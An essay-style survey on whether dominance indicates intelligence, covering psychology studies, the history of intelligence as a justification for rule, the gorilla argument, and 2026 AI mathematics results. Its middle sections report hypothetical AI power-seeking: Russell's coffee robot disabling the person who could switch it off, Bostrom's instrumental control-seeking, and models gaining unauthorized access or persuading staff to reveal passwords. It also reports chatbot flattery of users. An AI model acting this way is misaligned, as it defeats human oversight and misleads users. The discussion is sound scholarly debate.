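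Thomas Fuller, an African man enslaved in eighteenth-century Virginia, had great ability and almost no power. When he was about 70, two visitors asked him how many seconds a man aged 70 years, 17 days and 12 hours had lived. Fuller, who could not read or write, answered 2,210,500,800 in about a minute and a half. One of the visitors, who had worked it out on paper, told him the number was too big, but Fuller pointed out that the visitor had forgotten the leap years. Skill at arithmetic is only part of intelligence, but if we judged intelligence by dominance, Fuller's skill would not count at all.

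Examples like these show that dominance is not what makes something intelligent. Definitions based on achieving goals can avoid the same mistake by comparing all agents in the same environments, as Legg and Hutter's formula does, so that a king doesn't count as more intelligent just for having an army.

Dominance could still be evidence of intelligence, if intelligent people achieve it more often than others do. Suppose half the people in a profession are highly intelligent, and 60% of them reach senior posts while only 40% of the rest do. Out of every 100 people, 30 highly intelligent ones and 20 others will be senior, so a senior person has a 60% chance of being highly intelligent, compared with 50% for someone picked at random from the profession. If both groups reached senior posts at the same rate, seniority would not be evidence of intelligence.

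### How assertive people come to seem competent

*Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?* (2009), by Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff of the University of California, Berkeley, compared how able assertive people seem with how able they are. According to TIME's *Competence* (2009), the researchers put 68 graduate students into all-male or all-female teams of four to plan an imaginary environmental charity, with a $400 prize for the best team. The team members then rated one another's influence and competence, and independent observers did the same from video recordings. Both groups gave the highest scores for qualities such as "general intelligence" to the people who had spoken up most.

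Those people might have talked more because they had more to contribute. To test this, Anderson and Kilduff gave new teams mathematics problems from a business-school entrance test, after privately collecting each member's score on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college admission test. Team members again rated the more talkative people as better at mathematics. But the highest-rated people had not given the most correct answers, and their SAT scores did not explain the ratings. Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts* reports that the leaders' average SAT scores were the same as everyone else's.

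In an interview quoted in Management-Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, Anderson said that the most dominant quarter of participants offered answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36%, although the two groups were equally competent. Assertiveness was therefore no guide to mathematical ability in these teams, yet people relied on it. In addition, 94% of the time the teams adopted the first answer anyone called out, which may have been reasonable if that answer was usually right.

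Anderson and Kilduff's participants started out as equals, and the assertive ones gained influence partly by seeming competent. Their experiments therefore concern confident behaviour more than existing power. An older experiment by Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz (1977) comes closer to testing power. They randomly assigned students to be questioners or contestants in a quiz, and told the questioners to write difficult questions from their own knowledge. On a 100-point scale of general knowledge, the contestants rated the questioners at about 67 and themselves at about 41. The contestants gave too little weight to the questioners' randomly assigned advantage of choosing the topics.

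These were all short meetings between people who did not know one another well. Cheng and colleagues (2013) separate dominance, which gains influence through fear, from prestige, which gains it through respect for someone's skill. Darwinian Business' *The rise and fall of the dominant leader* (2019) describes a study that followed groups of students over a semester. Dominance brought status at first but lost its effect within weeks, while prestige brought increasing status over time. Observers seem to rely less on assertiveness once they have seen how well people work. Even at first sight, winning by force does not always impress observers, as Heider and Simmel found with their large triangle.

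### Denying minds to animals that people eat

People may also see less mind in whatever they have power over. Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues tested this in *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012) by asking 71 Australian students to rate 32 kinds of animal on ten mental capacities, including pain, fear, memory and planning, and to say whether they would eat each one. After excluding eight vegetarians, they found that animals people were more willing to eat tended to get lower ratings for mind, with a correlation of −0.42.

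This correlation has two possible explanations. People may avoid eating animals that they think have complex minds, or they may play down the minds of animals that they want to eat. Bastian and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by changing the situation while keeping the animal the same. In one experiment, 66 meat-eaters rated a cow or sheep described as grazing, and later rated the other animal after reading that it would go to an abattoir. In another, 120 students rated one of the animals, wrote an essay on how meat reaches the supermarket and then rated the other animal. Half had a plate of beef or lamb in front of them that they expected to eat afterwards, and the others expected to eat an apple.

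Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024, *Meating of the Minds*) publicly registered their prediction, then repeated the basic comparison with two samples of American meat-eaters, the first of 311 people and the second of 232. The table gives average ratings of the animals' mental capacities on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Situation | Comparison rating | Rating in this situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2012: told that the animal will be slaughtered | 4.30 | 4.08 |
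| 2012: about to eat meat | 4.31 | 4.03 |
| 2012: about to eat an apple | 4.40 | 4.38 |
| 2024, first experiment: reminded of slaughter | 4.84 | 4.64 |
| 2024, second experiment: reminded of slaughter | 4.98 | 4.86 |

Reminders of slaughter lowered the ratings, but only slightly. In the 2012 abattoir experiment, everyone rated the grazing animal first, so people might have become less generous as they went on. The first 2024 experiment varied the order, and ratings still dropped. In the second, a written description of slaughter reliably lowered ratings only when shown with a picture of it.

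Bastian and colleagues explain the drop by arguing that people who dislike harming animals but want to eat meat feel less conflict if they believe the animal has little mind. This explanation concerns a particular motive, and the scale covers hunger and pain as well as thought, so the experiments do not show that power over something always makes it look stupid. They do suggest that observers' own interests can affect how much mind they see in the same animal. People who rely on an AI system all day might have a similar motive to think of it as mindless, though the experiments did not test judgements of machines.

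According to an essay in Noema, humans have another advantage in such comparisons. If people take themselves as the model of intelligence, they will always score higher than animals.

### Intelligence as a justification for rule

Rulers have also used claims about intelligence to justify their power over other people. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, traces this argument to ancient Greece. Plato proposed the then radical idea that philosophers should rule. His pupil Aristotle used differences in reason to defend the existing order. He thought some people were born to rule and others to obey, and that someone without reason was "a slave by nature". He also thought that men generally had more reason than women, and humans more than other animals.

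For most of the next two thousand years, according to Cave, Europeans valued piety above mental ability, and monarchs claimed to rule by divine or inherited right. From the seventeenth century, Aristotle's argument became useful again to republicans, who wanted to replace hereditary rulers with what Thomas Jefferson called "a natural aristocracy" of virtue and talent, and to colonial powers, which wanted a moral justification for conquest. The colonial powers took their superior technology as proof of superior intellect, and their intellect as a reason to govern others.

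The colonial argument was circular because it used dominance as evidence of intelligence and then used intelligence to justify the dominance. Conquered or enslaved people could hardly disprove it, because their subjection was treated as evidence that they were less intelligent. The justification would fail even if the rulers had been more intelligent, because intelligence does not give anyone a right to govern other people.

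Intelligence testing later gave these rankings a scientific appearance. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", argued in 1869 that mental ability was inherited and determined success in life. Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find children who needed special education. American psychologists, several of them active in the eugenics movement, adapted it to rank everybody, and tested 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results in 1923 to rank Europeans and black Americans by race. Cave says this work contributed to stricter American immigration laws. Brigham later admitted that his racial analysis had no basis.

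Cave thinks this history makes the fear of superintelligent machines easier to understand. If people have absorbed the idea that the more intelligent are natural masters, they will expect a more intelligent machine to enslave them. He adds that affluent white men, whose position this idea has long served to justify, have the most to lose from such a machine. That could explain why, as the researcher Kate Crawford observed in 2016, they were the loudest voices on the subject. Cave doesn't conclude that intelligence tests are worthless, and he takes no side on the science of general intelligence.

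This explains why people are afraid, but the fear might still be justified. Someone may worry about burglars because of a film and also have a broken lock. Judging whether the fear of superintelligence is reasonable requires examining the argument for it.

### The gorilla argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) by attributing humanity's dominant position on the planet to abilities that other animals' brains lack. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and he thinks that humanity's fate could depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this "the gorilla problem". He asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. One can set out the argument as follows:

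1. Humans have power over gorillas because they are more intelligent, not because they are stronger.
2. Greater intelligence could give machines power over humans in the same way.
3. People may build machines that are much more intelligent than themselves.
4. Such machines could therefore gain control over humanity's future.
5. If the machines' goals conflicted with human interests, people could then fare as badly as gorillas have.

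The argument is that intelligence is a cause of dominance. This does not imply that everything dominant is intelligent, so the success of bacteria is not an objection. Thomas Fuller's case does not refute the argument either, because something stronger can prevent a cause from having its usual effect, as slavery did for him. But the argument generalises from humans, the only species that has gained this kind of control, and humans differ from gorillas in more than intelligence.

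Holm and Banerjee (2024), in *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines*, question the first premise because it leaves the kind of intelligence unspecified. Dogs process smells and sounds better than people do, and by many definitions humans are not smarter than animals, yet humans have "conquered the world". Holm and Banerjee also point out that killer robots could be dangerous without being highly intelligent, so a machine's failure at tasks that people find easy does not make it safe.

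### Culture and individual brainpower

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains human success differently in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), attributing it mainly to cumulative culture, the tools and knowledge that people learn from one another and improve over generations. As evidence, he cites experiments in which young children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and causes, but were far better at learning from others.

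Henrich also describes explorers who could not survive in places where other people lived comfortably. When members of the Burke and Wills expedition ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861, they ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people used for flour. The explorers did not prepare it properly and grew weaker although they ate plenty. Burke and Wills died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were presumably as intelligent as their hosts, but they did not know how to prepare nardoo safely, and no individual was likely to work out the method in time.

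Henrich illustrates the general point with two imaginary populations, Geniuses and Butterflies. Each Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of making a certain invention in a lifetime, but only one friend to learn from. Each Butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance but ten friends. In both populations, anyone whose friend has the invention has a 50% chance of learning it from that friend.

Let g be the share of Geniuses who eventually have the invention. A tenth of them invent it, and the other nine-tenths learn it with probability 0.5g, so g = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5g, which gives about 0.18. Let b be the same share for the Butterflies. A Butterfly fails to learn the invention from any of its ten friends with probability (1 − 0.5b)^10, so b = 0.001 + 0.999 × [1 − (1 − 0.5b)^10], which gives about 0.999. About 18% of the Geniuses end up with the invention, compared with almost all the Butterflies, even though a Genius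 is a hundred times more likely to invent it.

Agüera y Arcas also thinks people give individuals too much credit. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book, he cites a study in which most participants, even frequent cyclists, could not correctly draw where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go. Cave makes a related criticism of a 2014 article by Russell, Stephen Hawking and two other scientists, which said that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave thinks this is false unless "intelligence" covers all human talents, including hard work and the ability to cooperate.

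If Henrich is right, the first premise of the gorilla argument overstates the role of individual intelligence, and a single brilliant machine might achieve much less than the comparison suggests. But AI systems, unlike a stranded explorer, do not have to start without culture. Agüera y Arcas describes language models as compressed versions of humanity's collective intelligence, because they learn from what people have written. Developers can also copy a model exactly, so every copy has the skills the original acquired in training. In Henrich's terms, AI systems could have many friends and learn from them almost perfectly. His account is therefore a reason to worry less about a single brilliant machine and more about large numbers of systems that share what they learn.

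### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Other critics accept that intelligent machines could become powerful but see no reason they should want to rule. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that being clever is different from wanting something. Humans have both intelligence and a desire for status because they evolved by competing with one another. Pinker had earlier accused people who predict an AI takeover of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

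Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019). They think that intelligence, like horns, helps social animals dominate one another but does not make them want to. Machines did not evolve by fighting for mates and food, so LeCun and Zador see no reason for machines to want dominance unless somebody builds that desire in.

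Bostrom agrees that intelligence and goals are separate. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, so great intelligence does not guarantee good intentions. He expects machines to seek control because control is useful for almost any goal. Whether a machine's goal is to cure cancer or make paperclips, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, gains resources and prevents people from changing that goal.

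In a 2019 online debate with LeCun, Russell described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button. It does this without hatred, an instinct for survival or a wish for power.

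LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. In Russell's example, a penalty of 0.02 for disabling a person would change the decision, because pressing the button would then be worth 0.98. LeCun added that designers could introduce more safeguards if they saw bad behaviour, and that the robot would have no reason to stay switched on once it had delivered the coffee. Their disagreement is largely about whether designers can anticipate the harmful shortcuts a very capable system might find, and whether it would still let them correct its goals afterwards, and neither question depends on whether machines have the instincts of apes.

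Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version of the claim that control is useful in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021). In a simplified example, an agent can either let somebody switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or go through a door to a hall with three rooms, each with a different outcome. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one the agent prefers, there is a 75% chance that it prefers to go through the door. With 99 rooms, the chance is 99%. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments of this general kind, keeping more options open is best for most possible goals.

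The proof concerns agents that always make the best choice and goals drawn from all possible goals, but developers do not choose goals at random, and the systems they train do not always make the best choice. Taking over a city would also require enormous effort from a robot and only slightly improve its chance of delivering one cup of coffee. The reply to Pinker and LeCun does show that a machine could seek control without any wish to dominate, but how likely this is depends on the machine's goals and on how easily it could gain control.

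### Monkeys, wheat and gorillas

Agüera y Arcas objects to the whole comparison between species. In a conversation published as Antikythera's *What Is Intelligence?*, he calls the expectation that a new kind of entity will replace humans "dominance-hierarchy thinking". He says such thinking comes from the way one monkey fights another for a mate, and makes no sense between species. His book explains that a dominance hierarchy lets aggressive animals of the same species live together, because they don't need to fight if they all know who would win.

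Agüera y Arcas uses wheat as an example of a relationship between species that does not fit this pattern. The anthropologist James C. Scott has described how farming damaged the health and freedom of individual people for thousands of years, while wheat spread over much of the world. People usually assume that farmers control wheat, but Agüera y Arcas thinks it is misleading to call either one the boss. He also observes that bacteria survived the evolution of more complex cells and gained new places to live, such as the guts of animals.

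This is a good reason not to imagine AI systems as rival apes competing for status. But it does not answer the gorilla argument, because humans have harmed gorillas without competing with them for rank. Humans cleared forests for farms and mines, and hunted gorillas for meat. The survival of bacteria is not very reassuring either, since a large group of organisms can survive while many of its species die out. Agüera y Arcas acknowledges that evolution has included die-offs and collapses.

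He is also optimistic because AI systems depend on people even more than people depend on one another. A system that needs humans to run its power stations would be foolish to harm them. But he also expects AI systems to do much more physical work soon, using robot bodies, which could reduce their dependence. They also wouldn't need an evolved instinct to behave like jealous or controlling people. Agüera y Arcas points out that language models can imitate such behaviour because they have to understand humans to deal with them.

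### Obedient tools and would-be rulers

Agüera y Arcas thinks the same hierarchical thinking underlies two opposite views of AI. Some people fear that superintelligent robots will enslave or exterminate humanity, while others insist that computers are mere tools humans use to dominate each other. If dominance is a poor guide to intelligence, both views can be mistaken.

People who think of AI as a mere tool may underestimate an obedient system. Agüera y Arcas complains that developers have made chatbots servile. When Google's Gemini helps him write programs, it often begins by telling him that he is absolutely right or by apologising for an oversight, although he makes considerably more errors than it does. A system's obedience doesn't indicate how hard a problem it can solve. In the teams Anderson and Kilduff studied, people underrated quiet members who were as good at mathematics as the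 talkative ones, and users could make the same mistake about a deferential chatbot. An obedient system can also be dangerous, because it may carry out a criminal's instructions as competently as anyone else's.

Conversely, a very able system need not seek control. Deep Blue had no aims beyond winning at chess, and AlphaFold's success with proteins is no reason to think that it seeks power. Even a system with much broader abilities might do no more than its users ask. Evidence that a system seeks control would have to come from its behaviour, not from a high score on an intelligence test. For example, it might try to prevent people from switching it off or acquire access that it doesn't need for its task.

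### Assessing power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that people who assess AI's effects should consider power instead of intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They point out that modern humans are biologically much like their ancient ancestors but can now alter the planet's climate. Better knowledge and tools gave them this ability, which agrees with Henrich's account.

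Narayanan and Kapoor divide the fear of superintelligence into two steps: greater capabilities might give AI systems more power, and that power might lead to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing. In their view, people who worry about superintelligence have largely given up on preventing the first step and instead try to ensure that very powerful systems have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining so much power, for instance by monitoring them, restricting their access and building in ways to shut them down.

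The proposal makes some comparisons easier. Suppose a company uses one copy of a language model to answer questions in a chat window, and gives another copy control of its servers and bank account. The two copies are equally intelligent by any definition based only on the model, but the second has much more power and needs much closer supervision. A simple program that controls a power station may need closer supervision than either of them. People can check what each system can change and who can stop it without first deciding how intelligent it is.

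A system's power is harder to assess when the system can increase it. A model good at finding security flaws might gain access that nobody gave it, and one good at persuasion might talk an employee into revealing a password. For reasons like these, Bostrom doubts that people could contain a superintelligent system for long. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, expect ordinary safeguards to improve along with AI. Evaluators could not settle that disagreement by listing a system's current permissions. They would also have to test whether it can get past its restrictions, which they could do without deciding whether it is intelligent.

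## Why standards rise when machines meet them, and why odd errors weigh so heavily

Most people will keep asking whether AI systems are intelligent, even if evaluators can do without the question. Answering it requires a standard, and people have often changed their standard for machines soon after a machine met it. The historian of AI Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, called the AI effect, in *Machines Who Think*. She wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, critics replied that this was not thinking. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that once researchers work out a piece of intelligence, people call it mere computation. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) repeats a quip attributed to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence": "As soon as it works, no one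 calls it AI anymore."

McCarthy's quip is about what people call AI. Software that reads printed text began as AI research and is now an ordinary phone feature, and people may have stopped calling it AI simply because it has a more specific name. McCorduck's critics, however, were judging the ability itself. Brooks suggests that such judgements arise because a process seems less impressive once somebody has explained it, and Minsky built the same idea into his definition of intelligence.

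### Chess before and after Deep Blue

For much of the twentieth century, chess looked like a good test of whether a machine could think. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, said in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, and that such a program might get bored and want to talk about poetry.

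Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second but could not discuss poetry or anything else. Hofstadter changed his mind in 1996, when an earlier version won a single game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, much as people can fly without flapping wings. Today a program on a phone can beat any grandmaster, and few people would call it intelligent for that.

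Hofstadter had a good reason to stop treating championship chess as a sign of general intelligence, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite chess as an example of a shifting standard. He had thought only general intelligence could produce play at that level, and he was wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an examiner thinks a new machine is equally likely to be a general thinker or a narrow program. In 1979 she might give a general thinker a 50% chance of playing chess like a champion and a narrow program a 1% chance. If the machine plays like a champion, she should be 98% sure it is a general thinker (0.50 ÷ 0.51). After Deep Blue she knows that narrow programs can play that well, and gives them a 50% chance too. The same performance now leaves her estimate unchanged at 50%.

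As Chollet argues, a person's skill at chess is still evidence of a general ability to learn. Chess also remains a hard problem, so Deep Blue had at least a narrow kind of intelligence by Minsky's definition. But the inference from chess to other abilities failed for the machine. People who conclude that chess never took intelligence go too far, since Kasparov clearly used intelligence to play it.

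### Telling a correction from an excuse

Other changes of standard are harder to defend. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, describes a "shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do whatever it has just done, and that nobody ever denied it. They then name something else that would change their minds, and when AI does that too, they respond the same way.

Critics can best guard against this by saying beforehand what would count as evidence of intelligence and what they would conclude from it. Stating a standard in advance doesn't make it a good one, as Hofstadter's guess shows, but it lets others see when a critic has changed position and ask why. Critics who drop a test should also be able to describe the shortcut that let a machine pass it without intelligence. This was easy with Deep Blue because its designers could explain how its search worked.

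A new standard should also apply to people. If a mathematician still deserves credit for a proof after getting a useful hint from a colleague, then a hint alone cannot disqualify a machine. There can be good reasons to treat people and machines differently, as with chess, but the critic has to give them.

### How mathematicians and others received the results of 2026

Mathematics has since taken over the role chess once had. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, recount that AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. In September OpenAI released a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In October it released hundreds more results. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis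 that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is another of the seven and the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Some people had said in advance that a result like this would be a warning sign. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic would be when AI systems solved major mathematical problems, including the Clay Institute's. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, as saying that the hypothesis was the challenge people most often named as a warning sign. Hardly anybody expected a proof so soon. In August Scientific American reported that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier, and a week before the announcement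 forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But Marcus (2026), *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that it does not amount to AGI, because a brilliant mathematician had to guide the work for months. Marcus already had doubts in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a bet that listed five tests for AGI. One was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and none was proving a famous theorem.

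His point about guidance is partly fair. By his own account, Alpöge had them combine two ideas that were already present in a simplified setting, and guided them to the right situation to try something similar in. But he also writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and a doctoral student who did that after similar help from a supervisor would have shown great ability. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) also notes that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so the objection doesn't apply to those.

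De Toffoli and Duede object to the word "proof", arguing that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

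Mathematicians had said for years that understanding was the point of mathematics, although De Toffoli and Duede's definition can look like a standard raised after the event because the website that published their article bills it as radical and new. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), published in April before their article, opens with a remark by William Thurston, who died in 2012, that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves. In a June essay described by Fortune (2026), Michael Harris of Columbia University complained that the AI industry treats understanding as commercially worthless. In a lecture that summer, Terence Tao urged mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on digesting proofs, by which he meant explaining them and finding the right proof instead of the first one.

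| Standard | When somebody stated it | Whether the Riemann proof meets it |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of the Clay Institute's problems | About 20 years earlier, as Aaronson recalls | Yes, with human guidance |
| The code passes four checks that Buzzard listed | Eight days earlier | Yes |
| Mathematics gives people understanding | By 2012, by Thurston | Not yet |
| Nothing counts as a proof unless it gives people insight | Days afterwards, by De Toffoli and Duede | No |

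Buzzard's checks were whether the formal statement matched the informal one, whether the code compiled, whether it proved that statement, and whether it exploited a bug in Lean. The Lean community certified the proof the next day. One can agree with Thurston that a proof nobody understands leaves most of the work undone and still call it a proof. Even on the strictest definition, the objection concerns what readers gained from the argument and doesn't show that finding it took no intelligence.

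The defence that worked for chess is also weaker here, because IBM built Deep Blue for chess alone, whereas Claude is a general-purpose language model that can also write essays and software. Brooks's explanation fits badly too, because nobody understands how the discovery was made well enough to dismiss it as mere computation. A better reason for caution is that a computer can check mathematics, so a system can try many ideas and discard those that fail. It cannot do this so easily when it advises somebody on a marriage. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything one can definitely test, which would still leave out much of what people mean by intelligence.

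Not everyone played down the result. Aaronson (2026) jokingly used "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase that portrays language models as mindless imitators, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Many readers missed the joke and scolded him for insulting systems that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, turns something like the AI effect into an explicit rule for judging people. Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, would give authors no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if they did it by hand. The same lemma could therefore earn less credit each year as the tools improved. The rule is defensible as a way to reward what only people can contribute, and it need not imply that proving the lemma now takes less intelligence. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute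 for Advanced Study, quoted in Quanta Magazine, thinks mechanical reasoning will change what mathematics is, and that mathematicians will have to renegotiate what it is among themselves and with society.

### Experiments on what makes people human

One common explanation of the AI effect is that people want to keep seeing humans as special. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford University became interested in this when they noticed that people discussing the victories of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, tended to sound defensive and bring up what AI couldn't yet do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they tested the idea.

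They first drew up a list of 20 human attributes. AI arguably shares ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love, seemed distinctive to humans. About 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each, and put humans ahead on all 20, but only slightly on the shared ones.

Santoro and Monin ran five studies with 5,111 people in all. In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article on either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or the remarkable features of trees, then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes. In the last study, merely mentioning advances in AI produced the effect.

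Santoro and Monin called their finding the "AI effect", but it differs from what McCorduck described. They had expected people to rate the attributes humans share with AI as less essential after reading about AI. Instead, logic stayed as important as before, while love and humour became more important. They also asked what is essential to being human, not what is intelligent. Somebody could think that love matters more than logic and still consider a logical machine highly intelligent. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they add that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened.

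A later series of experiments did find a drop. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, studied "agency", meaning abilities such as planning, communicating and thinking. In the first experiment, 240 Chinese participants either read that robots such as ChatGPT had a remarkable degree of agency, read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner had very little, or read nothing. They then rated how essential these abilities were for humans compared with robots.

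| What participants read | Average rating, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans) |
|---|---|
| Robots have a great deal of agency | 4.65 |
| Nothing | 5.01 |
| Robots have very little agency | 5.20 |

The first group's rating was 0.46 standard deviations lower than the second's and 0.59 lower than the third's, which psychologists usually consider medium-sized effects. A second experiment with 350 people gave a similar result. In a third, 330 people read about recent progress in robotics, and then read either that robots' behaviour shows humanlike agency or that it does not. Those who read that it does rated agency as slightly less essential to humans than the others did.

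These results are hard to interpret because the scale has humans at one end and robots at the other. Someone who has just learned that robots plan well might answer closer to the robot end while still thinking planning just as essential to people. Xu and colleagues found a drop where earlier researchers had not. They suggest this is because the earlier lists included abilities that people had long shared with machines, such as computation and detecting sounds. But Santoro and Monin's list also included logic and language, so this can be only part of the explanation.

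Other studies complicate the idea that people simply retreat to whatever machines lack. According to a summary of *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, people who had seen ChatGPT at work doubted that even the capacity to feel was unique to the human mind. PsyPost reports an experiment in which an emotional, dancing robot with moderate abilities led people to see other humans as less human. The effect reversed when the robot had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision.

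The evidence from art comes closer to showing a change of standard. *Defending humankind* (2023) found that people liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as AI-made, especially if they believed creativity was uniquely human. In an experiment in *Moving the Goal Posts*, people who had first evaluated an AI-made sculpture relied more on criteria that hardly apply to AI when they then judged a human-made one. But these experiments were about art, and none tested whether people stop considering an ability intelligent once a machine has it.

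### Familiar and strange intelligence

Standards for machines also shift because people keep comparing machines with humans, who have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. The resemblance can be in what it does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and the two philosophers think AI is the strangest intelligence people have met so far.

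*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's October results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She found that this one used a completely new construction, which she called "alien craziness". She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI, and its citations often irrelevant. A referee who received such a paper from a stranger might well have thrown it away, because people who write like that rarely solve famous problems, but this proof came with a Lean certificate.

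Strangeness can also be an advantage. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman, quoted in Nature, compared another AI proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. They reject ranking all minds on a single line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They see no principled way to list the many kinds of goal and environment and decide how much each should count. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different figure.

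An invented comparison shows the difficulty. The scores are out of 100.

| Task | AI system | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 95 | 20 |
| Running a long project | 50 | 60 |
| Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen | 5 | 90 |
| Average, all tasks equal | 50 | 57 |
| Average, theorems counting for 60% and the others for 20% each | 68 | 42 |

The person has the higher score on the first average, and the AI system has the higher score on the second. Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If the AI system were better at all three tasks, it would score higher whatever the weights. But Leike and Hutter's result means that no agent could be better than another in every possible environment.

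On this view, AI might never go through a roughly humanlike stage. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take up a suggestion by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes AI systems that far exceed people in some respects and fall well short in others. Schneider warns that people may be caught off guard if they wait for a machine that acts just like a person as a sign that superintelligence is near.

### What an absurd error shows

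Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make an AI system fail. Changes too small for people to notice can make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, give a completely wrong answer. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2015 that such classifiers had built a "Potemkin village" that works on ordinary pictures but turns out to be a fake on other inputs. Marcus argued in 2018 that people had credited these systems with concepts they did not have.

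Andrew Ilyas and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2019. They altered photographs so that a classifier mistook a dog, for instance, for a cat, and labelled each photograph with the classifier's wrong answer. Then they trained a new classifier only on these photographs, whose labels would have looked like nonsense to a person. It sorted ordinary photographs into ten categories with about 63% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The changes, though invisible to people, must therefore have contained real information about what cats look like, and the original classifier had responded to it consistently.

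Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a mistake no human would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, shows only that a system has a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and fall for optical illusions. Nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence, although a creature immune to the illusion might find the error ridiculous.

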